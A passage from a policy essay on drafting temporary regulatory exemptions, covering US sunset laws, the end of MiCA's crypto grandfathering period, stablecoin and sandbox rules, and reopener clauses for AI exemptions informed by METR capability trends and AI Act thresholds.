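Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* relies mainly on history and theory, so the best numbers on reviews come from American state governments. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. These laws put end dates on agencies and licensing boards and required a review before each date. Because they covered many bodies, most of them obscure, the results are a less selective sample than a handful of well-known cases.

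A 1982 study by the advocacy group Common Cause counted roughly 1,500 agency reviews. Legislatures had closed about one agency in five, changed nearly a third and renewed the rest as they were. Many of the closed agencies were small or inactive. If exemptions ended as often as those agencies did, the renewal chance in the duration formula would be 0.8, and a two-year exemption with no limit on renewals would last ten years on average.

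The reviews were also expensive. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Texas kept its programme, which has a permanent commission and staff. By its own count, the programme has closed or merged about 90 agencies since the late 1970s.

Reviews have had much less effect on licensing rules, which organised groups defend. In a 2015 article, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight occupations that states had stopped licensing over forty years, and states later licensed some of those again. An exemption that a whole industry depends on is probably more like a licensing rule than an inactive board.

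The tax provisions that Kysar studied support the same conclusion. Congress created the research credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and made it permanent in December 2015. In between, it renewed the credit retroactively after every lapse except one, which lasted a year from mid-1995. Congress also changed how companies calculate the credit, so the renewals weren't entirely automatic.

### Lobbying and the burden of passing a bill

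Kysar's objection that end dates mainly create occasions for lobbying fits much of this record. The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, is already asking for at least eight more years of the spaceflight bar in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*. Companies that rely on the cyber law have had to campaign for it through four deadlines in a little over a year. Paul's demand over speech shows that legislators can use a deadline to extract unrelated concessions.

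Gersen's account of defaults implies that somebody has to lobby whether or not an exemption has an end date. An end date shifts that work to the people who want the exemption to continue, as it did for California's employers.

How much the burden shifts depends on whether an extension needs its own bill or can be added to a budget. Separate bills to extend California's exemption failed, and so have attempts at a long renewal of the cyber law. But governments have to pass budgets, and adding a line to one is easy. All three renewals of the cyber law passed in spending laws, as did the last five temporary renewals of the internet tax ban. Separate bills can also succeed, as Utah's did.

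A drafter can't stop a later legislature from extending an exemption. But several of these deadlines fell on or near the start of a budget year, so a last-minute extension in the budget was almost the default. A deadline a few months later would make that a little harder, and a duty to publish the accident data six months before the deadline would give opponents something to use. A later date doesn't always prevent an extension, since Congress extended the spaceflight bar in a defence act shortly before a January deadline. Making extension harder also makes accidental lapses more likely. That risk is reasonable for an exemption from the second-brake rule, where a lapse means that new robots get a second brake, but harder to justify for a law like the cyber act, where almost everyone agrees that the protection is useful.

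## Moving exempt firms to full rules: crypto and fintech

The EU's exemption for existing crypto firms ended on 1 July 2026, the latest date EU law allowed. Hundreds of firms had no licence by then, and some still held customers' money. Anyone drafting a temporary exemption has to decide in advance what unlicensed firms may still do when it ends, and how customers will get their property back.

### The crypto exemption

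The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires a licence for firms that trade crypto-assets for customers or hold them in custody. Article 143(3), reproduced in the European Securities and Markets Authority's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States* (2024), exempted firms that had lawfully provided these services before 30 December 2024. They could continue until 1 July 2026, or until a regulator granted or refused them a licence if that came sooner. A member state could shorten or drop the exemption if it thought its old rules were less strict than MiCA, but it could not extend it.

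ESMA's *Grandfathering clause and applicable AML laws* (2024) reports the European Commission's answer that firms registered only under anti-money-laundering rules also qualified. The exemption therefore covered firms whose regulator may never have checked how they looked after customers' coins. ESMA worried about this early on and asked member states to allow no more than 12 months, according to Arthur Cox's *MiCA*. ESMA's list, which it has updated since 2024, shows that 12 of the 27 member states chose the full 18 months anyway.

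| Length | Member states | Exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania, Spain | 1 July 2026 |
| 12 months | Austria, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, Slovakia | End of 2025 |
| 9 months | Sweden | End of September 2025 |
| 6 months | Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia | End of June 2025 |
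| Not announced | Belgium, Portugal | |

Some of these periods were plans that states had not yet written into law. Spain extended its period as late as December 2025, and other states had extended theirs earlier (Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta, 2025, *MiCA cliff edge risk in Spain mitigated as ESMA updates list*). So firms in Europe got more time near the deadline, much as American firms did, but states could only move their dates within the EU limit of July 2026. Going past it would have required a new EU law.

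The differing periods created a problem for firms operating across borders. A MiCA licence from one member state is valid in all of them, but each state's exemption applied only within that state. ESMA (2024) gave the example of a firm applying in a state with a 12-month period while serving customers in a state with a six-month one. If its licence took the full 12 months, the firm could not legally serve customers in the second state for up to six months, even though nothing was wrong with its application.

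### Late, pending and withdrawn applications

If an exemption has no application deadline, a firm can wait until the last week to apply. Several states added their own deadlines. Denmark required firms to apply before 30 December 2024, when the exemption began, and Czechia required them to apply by 31 July 2025. Italy's deadline was 30 December 2025, which left its regulators six months to decide.

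MiCA gave no extra time to firms whose applications were still pending when the transitional period ended. ESMA (2025) told national regulators to treat "last minute" applications with considerable caution and hold them to the same standard as any other, even if the firm had to close while it waited. The firm therefore bears the risk of a slow regulator, which the public bears under the American rule on renewing vehicle exemptions.

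The European choice is right for a firm that applied in June 2026 but harsh on one that applied a year earlier and was still waiting. A short extension for firms that applied on time, like the one in the robot renewal clause, would protect only the earlier applicant.

MiCA also left a gap, because it ended a firm's exemption when its application was refused but didn't mention withdrawn applications. A firm that expected a refusal in early 2025 could have withdrawn its application and, unless a national deadline caught it, kept trading for another year. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, withdrew its Greek application in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Binance maintains commitment to EU, seeking more licences in Asia*. The exemption had so little time left that withdrawing gained Binance almost nothing. Drafters should still make withdrawal end an exemption, as refusal does.

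Ecovis' *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended* reports that Poland's president rejected the national law three times and that the country had issued no licences by the deadline. Greece, Hungary and Romania had not issued any either. Polish firms could apply in another country, but they usually had to set up a company there. A legislature that sets a licensing deadline should make sure that a regulator can issue licences well before that date.

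### How many firms got through

By the most common estimate, about 1,200 firms held registrations under the old national rules. KPMG (2026) counted about 216 licensed firms in June 2026, and Ecovis counted 244 on 1 July. Either count is roughly a fifth of the earlier total. Ecovis estimates that 75% to 80% of the earlier platforms have left the market or are leaving it. *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026) reports data from the research firm Kaiko that put the share slightly lower a week before the deadline.

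These shares are rough. Hogan Lovells' *As MiCA's transitional periods expires, Europe's crypto market faces a reckoning* uses a baseline of more than 3,000 registrations, over 1,400 of them in Poland, which would make the share about one in twelve. A single firm could hold registrations in several countries, and many registered companies probably had few customers or none. Some licence holders may be newcomers that never used the exemption. Most registrations did not turn into licences, but the counts don't measure how many customers had to move or whether the firms that left were bad ones.

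Hogan Lovells also argues that strict licensing may push customers towards unregulated services. It cites the European Systemic Risk Board's finding that EU investors were still buying non-compliant stablecoins on decentralised exchanges, but admits that the evidence is limited so far.

### What happened to customers' money

In its April 2026 *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA*, ESMA said it expected any firm without a licence to have completed its closing plan by 1 July, for example by moving customers' coins to a licensed firm or to a wallet that the customer controls. It expected national regulators to check the plans. It also told customers to check that the exact company named in their contract was licensed, because a licence held by one company doesn't cover others with the same brand.

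Eight days before the deadline, ESMA (2026) issued more practical instructions. Unlicensed firms had to stop advertising and taking new customers. They could only help existing customers sell or transfer their coins, and could keep custody only as long as strictly necessary for an orderly exit. They also had to tell customers repeatedly what was happening and set a date for closing any remaining positions. This amounts to a closing period, which Article 143(3) doesn't provide. Without one, a firm that still held customers' coins on 2 July would break the law by keeping them but couldn't simply abandon them.

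A week before the exemption ended, a Binance executive told Reuters that "Binance is not leaving Europe", although its failed licence application in Greece threatened access for millions of users (*Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*). Days later the company said it would suspend services in several EU countries (AFP's *Binance to suspend crypto services in several EU countries* (2026)). It has since told customers in France, Spain, Italy and Poland that their accounts will close on 31 December, six months after the exemption ended. A Binance spokesperson linked the restrictions to the end of the transition (EconoTimes' *Binance France Sets Dec. 31 Closure Date for Affected Accounts* (2026)). On 1 December neither Binance nor its rival Bitget appeared on ESMA's register of licensed firms (iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (2026)).

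Customers can still withdraw, but those who wait would pay a monthly fee. A Taiwanese report, 品傳媒's *幣安歐盟撤退擴及四國 西班牙、義大利、波蘭帳戶12月31日關閉* (2026), describes a notice that CoinDesk obtained and Binance had not directly confirmed. Under the notice, Binance would charge 0.025% of the balance or 10 USDC, whichever is higher, each month from 29 November. USDC is a token worth about one dollar, so the 10 USDC minimum would apply to every balance below about $40,000. Binance would charge the fee twice before closing the accounts, so a customer with $20 left would lose all of it.

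ESMA had asked for closures without "undue economic harm" to clients, but this fee for leaving property with a closing firm falls hardest on the smallest accounts. A fee does get customers to move their property, and some ignore every email. If the law had barred closing firms from charging such fees, there would be no need to argue about what "undue" means.

### Staged dates in the American stablecoin law

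A *stablecoin* is a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to hold a licence and back every coin with safe reserves. It applies to issuers before exchanges.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2026 | Deadline for regulators to finish their rules |
| 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules if that is sooner | Only licensed firms may issue stablecoins in the United States |
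| Up to 12 months after that start date | Latest end of a waiver for certain firms with a pending application |
| 18 July 2028 | Exchanges may no longer sell Americans coins from unlicensed issuers |

The gap between the start date and July 2028 protects people who already hold a coin whose issuer fails to get a licence. The issuer has to stop making new coins, but holders can still sell theirs on an exchange for about 18 months. During that time, exchanges can keep selling a foreign issuer's coins only if the issuer is able to carry out lawful American orders, such as freezing a token.

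The act also deals with pending applications, which MiCA left to supervisors. Federal regulators may waive requirements for up to a year for bank subsidiaries and federally licensed types of issuer whose applications are pending on the start date. A regulator has 120 days to decide on a substantially complete application, which is approved automatically if the regulator misses the deadline. This protects firms from delay, but a weak issuer could get a license because an agency was short of staff.

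Regulators were still proposing rules in early 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed its application procedure in December 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, followed in February 2026 with a much broader proposal that included reserves and redemption. The January 2027 date applies whether or not these rules are finished. To be sure of an answer by then, a firm had to complete its application by 20 September 2026, only two months after the deadline for the rules. A fixed start date stops slow rulemaking from extending an exemption, but the drafter should leave more than two months between the final rules and the last day a firm can apply and be sure of an answer in time.

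### An exemption that few firms used

Since March 2023, the EU's pilot regime for distributed ledgers, Regulation 2022/858, has let firms ask for relief from some EU securities rules so that they can trade and settle shares, bonds and fund units on a *distributed ledger*, a database that many computers keep in matching copies. One firm can handle both trading and settlement, which the ordinary rules keep separate.

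Under the regime, firms can admit only shares of companies worth less than €500 million, bond issues of less than €1 billion and funds with less than €500 million in assets. The total value on one operator's system can't exceed €6 billion when it admits a new security. If rising prices later push the total to €9 billion, the operator must start moving its business to the ordinary rules. Every operator must have a public plan for this move from the start, covering what happens to customers if it outgrows the regime, loses its permission or shuts down. Few exemptions have a better exit provision, though hardly any operator has come close to needing it.

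In its June 2025 review of the regime, ESMA counted three authorised operators after more than two years. Firms' reasons for staying away included the caps, the difficulty of settling in central bank money on a ledger, and doubt about how long the regime would last. Each permission lasts at most six years, and the law required a review in 2026, after which the regime could be extended, made permanent or ended. The Commission had explained that nothing would expire automatically in 2026, but a firm deciding whether to build a trading system could not know the review's outcome.

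The complaint is plausible, since a settlement system takes years to pay for itself. But firms that simply wanted looser terms would make the same complaint, and nobody can separate the effect of the regime's uncertain duration from that of the caps. In December 2025 the Commission proposed raising the €6 billion limit to €100 billion, opening the regime to all types of financial instrument and giving firms more assurance that it will last. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Operators including 21X and Securitize then pressed legislators to pass the ledger changes ahead of the rest of the larger package.

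A drafter can avoid much of the uncertainty about an exemption without making it permanent. The clause could state that a review can't shorten any permission already granted, and that a firm whose permission ends has two years to move to the ordinary rules. The firm could then plan for the worst case.

### What sandboxes have been shown to do

Britain's financial sandbox prepares firms for full rules during the test. Most firms need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before they start, and the FCA limits that authorisation to the test. A firm that wants to expand asks the FCA to lift the restrictions, so it doesn't have to start over. Each firm must also have an exit plan that lets it stop at any point with little harm to customers. In the first year the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test.

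The best-known study of sandbox results is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche. Because the FCA admitted firms in groups, months apart, the paper could compare firms that had already entered with firms that entered later and with similar firms that never entered. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The gains seem to come partly from investors learning more about the firms and partly from lower regulatory costs.

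The most obvious problem is that the FCA picks promising firms. Comparing early with late entrants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to launch, which is also when it would look for money. The extra capital may also have come from investors who would otherwise have backed a rival, in which case the sandbox moved investment without adding any.

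The study doesn't measure whether customers lost money or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw. A firm could raise capital, survive for years and still treat its customers badly. What regulators learn is the reason for temporary exemptions that matters most for later rules, and it has the least evidence behind it. *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) introduces research by Guio Español and Koenig, who similarly argue that people have judged sandboxes mainly by innovation and market access, both vague measures.

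Ruschemeier also addresses the objection that sandboxes favour chosen firms over their competitors. She would bar the largest technology companies from sandboxes and limit access for other well-resourced firms. Research on Brazil's central bank in the same collection identifies a further risk that regulators will come to depend on the firms they supervise.

Supporters can reply that small firms gain most, because investors know least about them and they can't afford a large legal department. Cornelli and colleagues found stronger effects for smaller and younger firms. This eases the concern about dominant companies more than the concern about equal treatment, since a small firm the FCA rejected still competes with one it accepted. Open conditions like those of Australia's scheme do more for equal treatment because officials have less chance to pick favourites, though officials also know less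 about each test.

If a firm keeps its relief after a successful test while everyone else follows the old rule, its temporary advantage becomes a lasting one. The regulator should either bring the firm under the ordinary rule or change that rule for all firms. The EU AI Act treats evidence from its sandboxes sensibly. Ruschemeier explains that a firm leaving a sandbox gets an exit report, which authorities must take into account but need not treat as proof of compliance.

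### Checklist for an exit clause

The same questions arise for the lifting robot if its maker can't fit a second brake by the deadline, because patients will still need their existing robots repaired.

1. **Last day.** Name the date, and say who may move it. If regional authorities can shorten the period, say what happens to firms that work in several regions.
2. **Rules and regulator.** Require the final rules, and an office able to accept applications, at least six months before the application deadline.
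3. **Application deadline.** Set it earlier than the last day by at least the time a decision normally takes.
4. **Pending applications.** Extend the exemption for a fixed number of months if the firm filed a complete application on time, and for nobody else.
5. **Early end.** End the exemption when the regulator refuses an application or the firm withdraws it.
6. **Closing period.** List what a firm without a licence may still do, and for how long. The robot maker could go on repairing old robots, but not sell new ones.
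7. **Customers' property.** Require the firm to keep it separate from its own, ban charges for leaving it there, and name where unclaimed property goes.
8. **Notice.** Require at least three dated notices to each customer, the first of them before the last day.
9. **Closing plan.** Collect it when the exemption starts, with money set aside to carry it out, because a firm that fails to get a licence may have little left by the end.

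## Keeping the power to act before the term ends

A renewal decision may come only every two years, but an AI product can gain a dangerous ability in a few months. A reopener clause lets the regulator change or end an exemption mid-term. Its drafter has to decide which events trigger it, who will watch for them, what the regulator must prove and how soon the change takes effect. A firm that files its closing plan at the start will be ready if the regulator has to end the exemption early.

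### How much can change in one term

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

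In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. In its 2026 update, which included more long tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about four months since 2024. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months.

| Legal interval | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, the longest Parliament and the member states can take to object to certain changes to the EU AI Act | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
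| 1 year, between California's reviews of its AI law | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years, a common first term for an exemption | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 4 years, between full reviews of the AI Act | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. The two-year row is easier to picture. METR put the task length for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If a legislature had granted a two-year exemption that month, models would be able to do 25-hour tasks by the end of it at the slower pace, and 146-hour tasks, or nearly four working weeks, at the faster pace.

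So far, progress looks closer to the faster pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's horizon estimates as 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the second figure could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes forecasting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released weeks later had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

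A model that can complete tasks eleven times longer is not necessarily eleven times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

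A more serious doubt is whether test results carry over to real work. Epoch AI, a research group, finds the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those inside the companies, and OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a two-year term is less alarming than the table suggests. It would still cover several generations of models, and nobody can predict which of them will have a dangerous ability. That uncertainty supports a reopener more than it supports any particular shorter term.

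### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. An AI firm granted a two-year exemption from a security rule in April 2025 would have been halfway through the exemption.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The lead mostly reflects skill at exploiting known software weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports a significant improvement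 in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence is weaker on *finding* vulnerabilities. A group of 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so companies were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

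Even the firmer finding would have been hard to turn into a legal trigger. A trigger based on incidents would have had no incident to act on, because Anthropic restricted the model before releasing it widely. A trigger based on test scores might have missed the jump too, because an early version scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several of the benchmarks that people first used were nearly at their maximum scores. The public learned of the risk because Anthropic tested its own model and chose to announce the result, which a regulator can't count on every developer to do.

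### Four kinds of reopener

| Reopener | Who detects the event | What the regulator must show | Speed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering incident | The firm, or hospitals and police | That a listed event happened | Days to weeks | The firm's report is late or incomplete |
| Capability or usage threshold | The firm or an outside tester | That a score or a count passed a stated figure | Days if automatic, months if someone must decide | The measure stops tracking the danger |
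| Scheduled review | The regulator | Whatever the statute lists | Only on the schedule, plus time to write a rule | A report appears and nothing changes |
| General emergency power | The regulator | A serious and urgent danger | Hours to weeks | Officials hesitate, or a court overrules them |

An incident trigger is the easiest to prove, which makes it a good minimum. American vehicle law has most of what such a trigger needs. NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect even if the vehicle is exempt from a standard. It must first hear from the maker and prove the defect, although most makers recall their vehicles before then. NHTSA can also end an exemption by finding that the exemption no longer serves the public interest, which is easier than proving a defect. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the 2025 version of the order gives them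 five days to report serious ones.

A system that relies on a company's own reports can fail, as the Cruise accident of October 2023 shows. One of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company's first reports to NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, left that out. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting hospitals, police and customers report too, and by making a false report a ground for ending the exemption.

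California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state learns of dangers through these reports, but they give it no new power to act.

An incident trigger also takes effect only after harm has occurred. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, because a late measure may no longer work even though officials know more by then. It compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before the disease has spread.

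### Thresholds that go out of date

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer can contest this decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

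Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold when technology requires it, so Reuel and Undheim (2024) are wrong to say in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that the act has no provision for updating it. They are right that the act doesn't say what evidence should prompt a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that the act has no automatic formula for updating the threshold, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Raising the threshold would free some models from duties, so the power to update it can be used to loosen the law as well as tighten it.

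The Commission makes these changes through a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Because the Commission must also draft the act and consult national experts, even a simple change is likely to take most of a year.

A single measure can also miss the danger altogether. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many thresholds missed the first *reasoning models*, which gained much of their ability from further training after the initial run. A fixed number eventually covers too much as well, including small firms using ordinary methods. Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of particular models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace the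 metric as well as the number.

Testing what a model can do gets closer to the real concern, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Access to evidence is another problem. METR could publish its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company, so a regulator with a capability trigger needs its own right to see such evidence in confidence.

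Usage is much easier to count. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and the extra duties apply to a platform four months after the Commission designates it. A user count measures exposure directly, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is.

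The drafter should also decide who has to prove whether a change to a product matters. In aviation, the applicant does. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330, a standard for the software tools engineers use to build aircraft systems, defines which changes require a new approval. A firm that wants to skip the approval must show that its change falls outside the definition. An AI developer could do the same by running the regulator's tests on each major update.

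### A power that doesn't reach the exempt products

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. The new use must fall within one of the areas already on the list, such as employment or essential services. Adding a new area requires a new law. The new use must also be at least as risky as those already listed, and the Commission has to weigh a list of factors, including documented reports of harm.

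*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to change the list. The paper does not see this as necessarily a defect, since a rule that tries to foresee every case will miss some. That reasoning holds for the factors, but if the Commission had a duty to respond to a stated kind of evidence, it would still be free to decide either way and would find it harder to do nothing.

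The bigger gap is that the Commission can't use Article 7 to regulate systems that Article 111 exempts. Annex III covers AI that prices life and health insurance but not home insurance. Suppose the Commission adds home insurance in 2029. A pricing system first sold in 2028 would have to comply, perhaps after a transition period. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 would remain exempt unless its design changed.

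The same wording seems to block the act's broader safety power. Article 82 lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous. Article 111 applies the regulation to operators of old systems only after a significant design change, which, read literally, excludes Article 82 until then. Other laws, such as those on product safety, may fill part of the gap. One sentence keeping Article 82 in force for old systems would have avoided the question.

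### Whether scheduled reviews change anything

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that commit to producing new knowledge and revise their rules in response. They looked for examples in American environmental, health and safety regulation, and only a handful of about thirty candidates qualified.

The best-known example is the American air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. These are the EPA's decisions on three of the health standards since the first deadline, in 1980.

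| Pollutant | Standard changed | Standard kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles and dust | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2024 | 2020 |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 |
| Carbon monoxide | None | 1985, 1994, 2011 |

Eight of the fourteen decisions changed the standard. A review can properly conclude that a rule still works, so keeping the carbon monoxide standard isn't a failure. The delays are a clearer weakness. A review every five years would have produced 27 decisions by 2020, but the EPA had made only 13. It made its 1997 decision on particles after the American Lung Association sued to force one.

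Most scheduled reviews have no such committee or research programme. GAO reported in 2007 that reviews required by statute mostly left rules unchanged, while reviews that agencies started themselves led to changes more often. This may be partly because agencies choose to review rules they already want to change.

The reviews in AI law look more like ordinary reviews. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the high-risk list and the banned practices every year. A review of whether to add new areas to the list is due by August 2028 and a full review of the act by August 2029, and both repeat every four years. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department can't make the changes itself, and the legislature may not act on its advice for years. Article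 112 has more force where Article 7 also applies, because the Commission can then act on its own findings.

Europe's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people followed a public outcry, not a scheduled review. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of such images, and legislators added the ban to an amending bill already under discussion. The ban took effect about eleven months after the outcry and would probably have taken longer without that bill.

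*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries on their review clauses and gives its top mark only where specific technological advances trigger a review. Bennear and Wiener (2019), in *Adaptive Regulation*, distinguish rules that adjust automatically from those that need a new decision each time. Automatic adjustment is faster and harder to lobby against, but it works only for developments the drafter foresaw. An exemption can use both, pausing sales automatically at a stated injury rate and requiring a yearly review for everything else.

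### Emergency powers, and why officials hesitate

A general emergency power lets a regulator act on dangers that nobody listed in advance. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told pilots how to handle the fault but left the planes flying while Boeing prepared new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet throughout but misjudged when to use it, waiting until three days after a second crash killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. Most other regulators had already grounded the plane.

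Courts can also block an emergency measure. The American workplace safety agency may issue an emergency standard if workers face "grave danger". It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts stopped four of them and part of a fifth.

American agencies must normally publish a new rule and invite comments before it takes effect. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects this to apply to criteria for approving AI models, but notes exceptions, including one for emergencies. If an agency reopens an exemption and then has to write an ordinary rule, the old terms may stay in force for a year or more. The drafter can avoid this delay by stating in the exemption which rule applies as soon as the regulator suspends the exemption. In the robot example, that would be the second-brake rule.

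Whether a suspension comes before or after the hearing matters as much as the standard of proof. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, reached the American market in 2011 on preliminary evidence. A large trial reported in March 2019 found that it didn't work. The Food and Drug Administration proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, the maker asked for a hearing, and the drug came off the market only in April 2023. If the suspension comes first, the firm has a reason to hurry.

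### The objection that reopeners destroy certainty

An exemption is supposed to let a firm plan, and a firm can't plan around a permission that the regulator may withdraw at any time. Reuel and Undheim, who favour adaptive rules, list regulatory uncertainty among their drawbacks. Investors may also assume that the exemption will be withdrawn and demand a higher return, in which case it won't produce the innovation that justified it.

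The loss of certainty depends on how likely investors think the regulator is to act. Suppose the robot maker has a two-year exemption and earns the same profit every month. If investors see a 5% chance each year that the trigger will be met, the firm expects to lose about 1.2 of its 24 months of profit, or 5%. If the trigger is so vague that they put the chance at 25%, the expected loss is 5.6 months, or 23%. A narrow trigger therefore avoids most of this loss, but it also gives less protection, because a list of narrow triggers will miss dangers that nobody expected.

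A six-month notice period also cuts the expected loss in the first case from 5% to about 3%, but it lets the maker sell another 3,000 robots without a second brake. Notice makes most sense for changes that need new parts or a redesign. A rule on conduct, such as keeping a carer in the room, can start at once because nobody has to rebuild anything.

Kaplow's objection also applies to compensation, because a maker that expects payment has less reason to prepare for new rules. A regulator that has to pay out of its own budget may also put off acting. If a legislature needs compensation to get a bill passed, it can limit the payment to part of the cost of refitting, exclude lost profits, and pay nothing to a firm that hid an accident.

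Some evidence suggests that firms can tolerate a reopener. The FAA may cancel a commercial drone exemption because of unsafe conditions, and the commercial fleet has grown quickly anyway, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown with firmer guarantees. Firms also face political uncertainty without a reopener, since a legislature that can't adjust an exemption after a scandal may repeal it.

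For the lifting robot, a clause could combine these replies:

> The regulator may change or suspend this exemption during its term if exempt robots seriously injure more than 2 patients per 1,000 robots in any three months, if the maker withholds an accident report, or if the regulator finds an urgent danger to life that existed or became known after the exemption began. Conditions on how people use the robots take effect at once. A suspension of sales takes effect after 30 days, or at once if there is an urgent danger to life. The second-brake rule then applies to new robots. The maker may demand a hearing within 14 days, but the suspension stays in force until the hearing ends.

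Unlike revocation under the SANDBOX Act, the clause doesn't require a breach by the maker. It also lets the regulator set conditions for every user, whereas section 336(b)'s safety exception for drones only lets it pursue careless ones. Investors can estimate the chance that injuries will reach the stated figure, and the last ground covers unexpected dangers. Officials could stretch "urgent danger to life", so the regulator should have to publish its evidence within a week of relying on it. If the robots are connected, the maker might also send an update that stops them lifting people without a carer present on the day the condition takes effect, without waiting for technicians to visit each home.

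## Applying the steps to proposed bars on state AI laws

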